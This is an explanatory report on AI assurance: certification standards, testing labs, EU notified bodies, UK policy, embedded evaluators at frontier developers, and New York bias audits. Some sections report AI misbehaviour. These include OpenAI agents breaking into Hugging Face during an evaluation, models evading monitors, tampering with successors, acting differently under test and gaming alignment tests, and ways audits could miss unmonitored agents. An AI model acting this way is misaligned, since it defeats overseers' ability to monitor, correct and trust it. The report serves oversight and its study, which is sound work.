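The rules on audit time matter because certifiers compete on price, and the simplest way to lower it is to spend fewer days on the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to set the length of each audit based on factors such as the client's size, complexity, risks and number of sites. ISO/IEC 42006 adapts this to AI, where a company that trains its own models needs a longer audit than one of the same size that only uses a chatbot.

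To protect impartiality, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems and requires that someone who did not take part in the audit decide whether to certify. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits should normally wait two years before certifying that client. The client still pays the certifier, as it would pay an accountant.

Some firms are both accountants and certifiers. Aprio, a US accounting and advisory firm, gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify organisations against an international AI governance standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Like Schellman, it can offer a client an accountant's report or a certificate, each under different rules.

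### Certifying a product, or testing it

Two other kinds of accredited body examine the AI system itself.

| Route | Rules for the assessor | What the assessor examines | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | How an organisation manages AI | A certificate for the organisation |
| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | Whether a named product meets set requirements | A certificate for that product |
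| Laboratory testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | How a particular version performs in a stated test | A result, with its uncertainty where that matters |

A product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 evaluates a product against published requirements, often using a laboratory's results. Someone who took no part in the evaluation reviews the evidence before the certifier decides whether to certify the product. In many schemes, the certifier then keeps checking samples while the certificate is valid.

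This works well for a kettle, since each one produced is nearly identical to the one tested in the laboratory. But the refund company changed its agent's model or instructions 14 times in six months. A certifier that required a full retest after every change would be retesting the agent about every two weeks, while one that required no retests would soon have a certificate describing an outdated version. A workable scheme would have to define in advance which changes require a retest, and with language models even a one-line edit to the instructions can be significant enough to require one.

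ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, comes closest to what is needed to make AI results comparable. It lets a laboratory use a published method once the laboratory has shown that it can perform the method properly. A laboratory that invents or modifies a method must *validate* it, which means gathering evidence that the method suits its intended use. For example, the laboratory might vary the test conditions to see whether the results change, or compare its results with those of another method or laboratory.

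Many AI evaluators use a second model to decide whether the tested model's answers are harmful. To validate that step, a laboratory could have human experts grade a few hundred of the same answers without seeing the second model's grades. If the second model misses 5% of harmful answers in English but 20% in Arabic, the laboratory should correct for the difference or stop comparing results between the two languages.

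The laboratory must also identify the sources of uncertainty in its measurements and evaluate their effect. In the refund example, 12 of 600 attacks succeeded, or 2%. Chance alone gives that figure a standard uncertainty of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 600), or about 0.6 percentage points. Suppose further trials show that fresh attacks written to the same specification shift the result by another 0.8 points, and changing the scorer shifts it by 0.3. If these effects are independent, their combined uncertainty is √(0.6² + 0.8² + 0.3²), or about 1.0 point. Doubling that gives the usual 95% range, so the result is 2%, give or take 2 points.

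The agent had probably breached its 1% limit when chance was the only uncertainty counted, but a true rate below 1% is quite plausible once the other two sources are included. A laboratory that gives a pass or fail under ISO/IEC 17025 must therefore state its *decision rule*, which is how it takes uncertainty into account. One laboratory might fail any product with a measured rate above 1%, while another fails a product only if the whole range lies above 1%, so they would reach opposite verdicts on this agent from the same data.

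Laboratories that test AI have no reference quantity for harmfulness, whereas a laboratory that weighs things can trace its scales, through a series of calibrations, to the definition of the kilogram. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards, now runs a Centre for AI Measurement that may reduce this disadvantage. The government put £10.5 million into it, according to Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, and NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions quantifying uncertainty among the centre's aims.

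The centre is still choosing which testing problems to work on first, and in September 2026 it asked assessors, developers and buyers for their views. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result applies in the buyer's own setting. ISO/IEC 17025 helps most with the conditions and the uncertainty. It helps less with how far the result applies, because a laboratory can measure an agent's behaviour very precisely without knowing how the bank's own customers will talk to it.

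### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, to check some AI systems. Member states designate notified bodies to check products against EU law before they go on sale, and notify the European Commission of each designation. They often base the designation on accreditation.

Most high-risk AI systems will not need a notified body under the EU AI Act. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including hiring, education and access to essential services, the provider assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes remote face recognition, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, or a public authority if the system is for police or immigration use.

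AI in a product already covered by EU safety law goes through that product's assessment procedure. If a medical device needs a notified body, that body also examines the device's AI. General-purpose models fall under separate rules that require no notified body, so a frontier developer could sell a model across the EU without dealing with one, even though a hospital device built on that model might need one.

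When a notified body does examine a biometric system, it goes much further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, looking at both management and behaviour. It assesses the provider's quality management and technical documents, and it can examine the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

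These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the eight listed areas and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Missing standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. For biometrics, they also increase demand for notified bodies, because a provider without a standard to follow cannot assess itself.

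The supply of notified bodies depends on national governments, many of which missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that designate these bodies. The Commission lists every designated body in a public database, NANDO, but a provider needs one whose scope covers its kind of system, so the total matters less than the number in each field. The EU has had a shortage before, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines in its medical device law partly because notified bodies couldn't issue certificates fast enough.

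### Why the UK started with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecast £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. Less than a year earlier, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had projected £6.53 billion for 2035 if recent growth continued.

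Neither figure is a good measure of how many independent assessors exist. Of the 524 firms DSIT counted, 225 were AI developers and only 84 specialised in assurance. The market also includes training, advice and software tools. The roadmap mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms as well, but does not reconcile the two counts.

The government found four barriers. Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad, and none of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Firms struggle to find staff who combine technical, legal and governance skills. Assessors often can't get the information they need, because clients fear exposing commercial secrets or don't know what to share. Developers and assessors also have few places to work on new methods together.

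To improve quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting assurance firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope and decided to begin with the professionals. Demand for professional certification was already growing, and clients could see whether a firm employed qualified people. The government thought it might be too early for a regulated body, so it began with a code of ethics and a skills framework.

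The government deferred certifying processes for several reasons. Assessors often tailor their services to each client, so there may be no standard process to certify. Certification can also be slow and expensive, and the government pointed to Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, where approval took six months to a year on average. A certificate would also discourage assessors from updating their methods, and might imply a consensus that does not exist.

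On accreditation, the government argued that a general test of competence would be hard to write because assurance firms do such varied work, and that accredited certifiers had too few standards to use. It thought accredited certification of management systems was the most feasible option in the near term. UKAS was already running a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI gained accreditation within five months.

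Registering professionals first is sensible but does little to make results comparable. Two registered professionals with the same training could attack the refund agent in different languages, allow different numbers of attempts and report success rates of 2% and 9%. Certified processes would do more to prevent this, but the government postponed them.

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts and found similar doubts. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify them. Some worried that certification would not standardise practices enough to improve them. *Going pro?* recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, so that a certificate in auditing bank models would not imply skill in testing a social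 media system.

In June 2026, the UK government launched a consortium to build the AI assurance profession. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and its members include UKAS, BSI and NPL, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. It has an initial one-year term to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and requirements for access to information. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds that a professional register is a likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code. Auditors will probably be the first to get a professional certificate, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

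A month later the UK had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread technology policy across several departments. His government broke up DSIT, which had written the roadmap. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government's team of model testers, to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention AI assurance policy.

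The programme has survived so far. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) describes delivery of the roadmap as "well underway". Buckley works for techUK, a trade body helping to deliver it, but NPL's new centre is concrete evidence of progress. The roadmap's innovation fund was worth £11 million, far less than the additional £120 million that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces for the AI Security Institute, partly to develop technical standards.

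In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose connecting the two efforts. The Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would approve the firms that meet them. UKAS currently lacks criteria written by people who test frontier models, and this arrangement would provide them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that it would also take the Institute well beyond its present remit.

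### Is accreditation premature?

The risk of false consensus that the roadmap describes is a serious objection to accreditation generally. If nobody knows the right way to test a model, accreditation may only make a poor method look respectable.

Much of what an accreditation body checks doesn't depend on the test method. A laboratory can keep complete records, protect its staff from commercial pressure and handle complaints fairly even while researchers argue about how to test for deception. Accreditation also covers a defined scope, so a body could accredit a laboratory to test whether attackers can trick a payment agent but refuse to accredit its tests of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons. Since ISO/IEC 17025 allows laboratories to validate their own methods, they don't have to wait for one official method. UKAS calls a consortium on AI assurance a "living laboratory"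 for testing and refining different approaches.

This answer is convincing for the payment agent, because a laboratory can check its scoring against payment records that show whether the agent broke the refund policy. It is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, where an accreditation body would face the accounting partner's problem of judging whether the testers tried hard enough. Testers who use weak prompts can repeat a test ten times and get the same reassuring result. Nobody can safely or legally check that result by having novices follow a model's instructions for a nerve agent to the end. The accreditation body would need its own experts in frontier evaluation and would have to recruit them from the same small group that does the evaluations.

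Accreditation can also be slow. According to BMTA, UKAS was developing its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers by July 2024, and it accredited BSI 18 months later. That accreditation was for audits of management, which used familiar techniques. Tests of frontier models may well be obsolete after 18 months, and a laboratory that has to seek approval for each new method could end up using an old one because it is already approved.

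Requiring accreditation for tests of dangerous capabilities would therefore be premature, but there is little reason to delay it for management audits or for simpler tests with clear outcomes. Evaluators can follow the practices in ISO/IEC 17025 before they can be accredited to it. An evaluator that publishes how it validated its scoring, how uncertain its result is and which decision rule it used gives readers most of what they need to compare that result with another evaluator's, even without accreditation.

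## The case for specialist evaluators with deep access

An accreditation body checking tests for dangerous capabilities would have to recruit from the small group of people who run them. Supporters of specialist evaluators would rather have those people assess developers directly, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. They argue that the most serious risks come from how frontier models behave, how companies use them internally and what executives decide, and that outsiders can judge little of this without such access.

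Outside evaluators usually receive the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, criticises this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By the time outsiders see a model, the company's own staff may have used it for a long time, and a badly behaved model could already have started running without permission or tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

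Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo argues that the problem arose in development, long before the final version, so tests of that version could not have caught it. Such tests might still have revealed the tendency, but only after the break-in. Apollo would gain work from the access it recommends, but its point about timing holds whoever does the assessing.

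### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full system of audits along these lines. The proposal comes partly from people who would carry it out, since several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

They define a frontier AI audit as third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. By this definition, even good testing of a public chatbot isn't an audit if the tester lacks non-public information.

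The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because examining only one part can lead to what they call an abstraction error. Suppose a developer's public model refuses to write malicious code, but its engineers use a version without that safeguard. An evaluator could test the public model perfectly and still miss the greater danger. Harm can also result if someone steals a model from the computing hardware or if executives overrule the safety team the night before a release.

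The proposal covers only developers whose models are at most a year behind the best, and mainly models that the public cannot download. It would not cover the company with the refund agent. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A SOC 2 report that carves out the model's developer does not include that audit.

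They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer has replaced its monitor. Automated checks would cover the parts that change quickly, and auditors would periodically examine slower-changing ones such as governance. This would suit a frontier developer better than a three-year certificate, as long as someone notices when an assumption fails.

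### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they verify more for themselves and cover more of the company, which takes longer and costs more. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical developer that claims a monitor reads everything its internal AI agents do.

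| Level | Access | How an auditor might check the claim | Confidence gained | Deception this could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides about one system | Read the description of the monitor and test a copy of it | The copy works, but its use rests on the company's word | Exaggeration of how well the monitor works |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, from across the company | Compare logs with the company's list of agents, and interview staff | The monitor covers the agents on the list | Claims that the company's own records or staff contradict |
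| AAL-3 | Enough to check most important claims directly | Collect logs from the servers instead of accepting copies | The records are probably genuine and complete | Altered or selective records |
| AAL-4 | Enough to look for what the company has not disclosed | Account for all the chips that could run agents | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | A secret group of servers with unmonitored agents |

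AAL-1 was the best existing practice in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should meet at least this level, and that the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for research and pilots. An auditor could collect logs from one server today, but collecting them across a whole company without giving thieves a new way in is much harder.

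Accountants distinguish reasonable from limited assurance by how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. AALs put more weight on whether the company could be misleading the auditor. An auditor could read thousands of records and still be near AAL-1 if the company had chosen all of them. But an AAL doesn't specify the test method, so two AAL-2 auditors could report very different results for the same model.

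### Who works inside the developers

In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That commitment goes well beyond the White House accord's promise to hire an auditor or evaluator. People in the field call outsiders with this kind of access *embedded evaluators*.

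Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions, and it began with METR. The METR team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

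OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December and sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the assessors' work and Apollo's conditions for publishing.

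| Assessor | Scope | Access | Redaction | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information | No veto; METR can disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; restrictions on using conversations with staff |
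| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitors, is agreed in outline | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | OpenAI can remove confidential information | METR publishes independently, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
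| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Goodfire will publish lessons as it goes, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because danger from such models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its public report will contain nothing specific about that model. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so the board can act on a finding that customers and regulators never see.

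Apollo's restriction on conversations could also limit what it reports. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule prevents one person's mistaken memory from becoming a published finding. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish any other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

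Transluce has a similar right. It can ask OpenAI for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". They make it harder for a company to pass off a narrow assessment as a broad one, though they don't let readers check the evidence.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. Transluce itself says its pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Helping OpenAI's researchers find problems in training may do more for safety than another published report, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent conclusion to rely on.

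### What access changed at Anthropic

METR's recent work on research acceleration at Anthropic is the best test so far of what deep access adds. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can test each new Claude model, but they can't easily tell how much of its improvement over the last one came from AI doing the research.

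METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data and found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic broadly agrees with these conclusions.

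On the same day, METR published a critique of what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's public risk report had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

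The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the likely error in any such estimate. Even if the standard error were only 10% of the estimate, which is optimistic for something this hard to measure, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. The public statement was therefore technically defensible as a central estimate, but it didn't mention this chance, which was the most important uncertainty.

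The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, so the filing doesn't settle whether METR was right about July.

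METR needed the private text and the data behind it to find the gap between the two versions of the report, which testing the public Claude models could not have revealed. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument, in the same section of the February risk report, that the risk was low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly. By November, METR had gone beyond checking Anthropic's reasoning and produced its own estimate. In accountants' terms, it had moved from something like attestation towards a direct engagement.

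But outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different estimate.

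On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off".

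Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help rivals do the same. But the company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. It is somewhat reassuring that METR saw all of the redacted material and published conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic, though readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they will never see.

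### What deep access costs

The first drawback is that very few people can do this work. METR has staff at Anthropic and agreements for work at OpenAI, so two of the leading developers now depend partly on the same small nonprofit. A blind spot in METR's methods could affect both companies' assessments. Brundage and colleagues say that increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality is among the most urgent challenges for their own proposal.

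Each arrangement also has its own scope. Apollo is looking for models that undermine their developers, Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to find such behaviour, and METR is examining one training run. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and OpenAI will probably learn more from it than from repeating the same assessment. But if Apollo finds nothing worrying in its selected models and METR finds serious misbehaviour in its chosen run, readers will struggle to tell whether the two disagree or examined different things, and comparing OpenAI with Anthropic will be even harder.

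A common set of claims might make evaluators' results easier to compare. Apollo's *Principles* proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four such claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Another evaluator could assess the same four claims at Anthropic.

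Evaluators could still interpret the wording differently. One might count a week of attacks by two people as a "strong" test, while another might insist on training the model further to bring out bad behaviour. Both could report that strong tests found nothing. The criterion is unreliable by ISAE 3000's standard until somebody defines "strong".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing auditing and verification before the science can support them. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and work out better standards.

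This is a stronger objection to redacted expert reports than to deep access. If METR applied a well-established method to secret data, readers could have some confidence in the result without seeing the data, as they do with a financial audit. When the method is new, other researchers need the data to find out whether it works. Some of the evidence would help attackers or speed up competitors, so publishing everything isn't a complete answer. But a developer could still release more of the evidence on alignment and monitoring, where it has less reason for secrecy than for research methods.

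Access doesn't guarantee competence or consistency. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face may itself become an evaluator at Anthropic. Apollo says embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

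### Depth first, and shared work

Supporters reply that deep access has to come first, because comparable results have little use if every assessor examines the wrong thing. Two assessors could agree to a tenth of a percentage point on how often a public model refuses to write malicious code, without either knowing that the company has an unrestricted version internally. Evaluators who have seen how developers train and use their models can better decide what everyone should measure.

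There is some evidence that specialists can combine depth with a common approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions. The results are much easier to compare because one team asked similar questions at all four companies, but they can't show whether a different team would have reached the same answers.

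METR is also moving towards standard assignments. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it offers to assess three subjects for developers without payment: AI misbehaviour inside the company and whether training might be hiding something worse, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is accelerating research. If several developers accept the same assignments, readers can at least compare answers to the same questions. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare the terms of access, even where the findings differ in kind.

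The shortage of specialists is harder to solve, but they don't have to do all the work themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when no single auditor has all the necessary skills. An accounting firm could examine access records, changes and incident handling while the specialists test the models. Brundage and colleagues also support accrediting frontier auditors, with endorsements for particular specialisms, so their proposal allows for both experts and accredited bodies.

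Some questions need both kinds of work. Suppose an accounting firm finds that a developer's monitor covers 90% of what its internal agents do, and a specialist finds that it catches 80% of the dangerous actions it sees. If dangerous actions are equally common in covered and uncovered activity, the monitor catches 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8). If half of them occur in the uncovered 10%, perhaps because researchers turn off monitoring for their riskiest experiments, it catches only 40% (0.5 × 0.8). Neither assessor could calculate the overall share caught from its own results, and a reader couldn't calculate it from separate reports of the 90% and the 80%.

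Someone therefore has to understand both parts well enough to sign the combined conclusion. An accounting partner would struggle to do so when most of the evidence concerns a frontier model's behaviour, so the specialist should probably lead those assessments with the accounting firm as subcontractor, the reverse of what accountants propose. The specialist would then need to learn enough about controls to question the 90%.

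## The sceptical case and the record of compulsory algorithm audits

Sceptics doubt that it matters much who carries out an audit if nobody has agreed on what the assessor should look for. They argue that such an audit certifies little, reassures people more than it should and can shield a company from stronger scrutiny.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, make the sceptical case by comparing AI audits with audits of companies' environmental and social records. Environmental and social audits cover subjects from global warming to executive pay, so a certificate can become "cheap talk" that approves whatever the company already does. A company may also ignore a bad result, or use a good one to distract from other problems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil liberties group's test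 method. It faced legal action in California, Illinois and the EU over how it had collected its pictures of faces, which the accuracy figure did not measure.

Raji and colleagues also reject the investor Kai-Fu Lee's idea that outside watchdogs and concerned shareholders might work "even better than regulations". They don't oppose audits, but they conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account, and that much depends on the auditor's independence and access, the standards, and whether anyone publishes the report. Two laws already require outside audits of algorithms, which makes it possible to test this view.

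### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes testing for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity. The formula comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

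*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

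The calculation is simple, but auditors must first decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave these decisions to the auditors.

The choice of data can greatly change an audit's result. An employer may rely on data pooled from many users of the same tool, as long as it contributes any data of its own. Suppose the tool advanced 50 of an employer's 100 male applicants and 35 of its 100 female applicants, a ratio of 0.70. At other companies, it advanced 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are then 50% for men (500 of 1,000) and 48.5% for women (485 of 1,000), so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.97.

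If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found auditors who had used a random-number function to invent applicants' scores, so those audits contain no information about the tools.

Auditors must also decide whom to count. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the rule leaves them out of the ratio, though the employer must publish their number. Suppose 20 more women had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If they were counted, the impact ratio would be between 0.58, if the tool advanced none of them (35 of 120 women), and 0.92, if it advanced all 20 (55 of 120).

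An auditor may skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants out of the comparison. Groups above 2% can still be too small for a stable ratio. In one of the city's examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.33. One more high scorer would have raised it to 0.44, yet the rule doesn't require a margin of error. The required categories also exclude age and disability.

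The ratio also depends on the stage of hiring at which it is measured. For tools that score applicants, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The rule also treats each tool separately, though many employers use several in a row. Two tools with ratios of 0.85 would each satisfy the four-fifths rule, but together they would produce a ratio of about 0.72.

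The employer also decides whether the law applies. The rule covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, yet only one would need an audit because its recruiters give the score slightly more weight. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several companies put audits aside after the city adopted this definition, arguing that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

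### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) organised 155 students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to. Of 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University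 graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Those clients had a clear motive to withhold it, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

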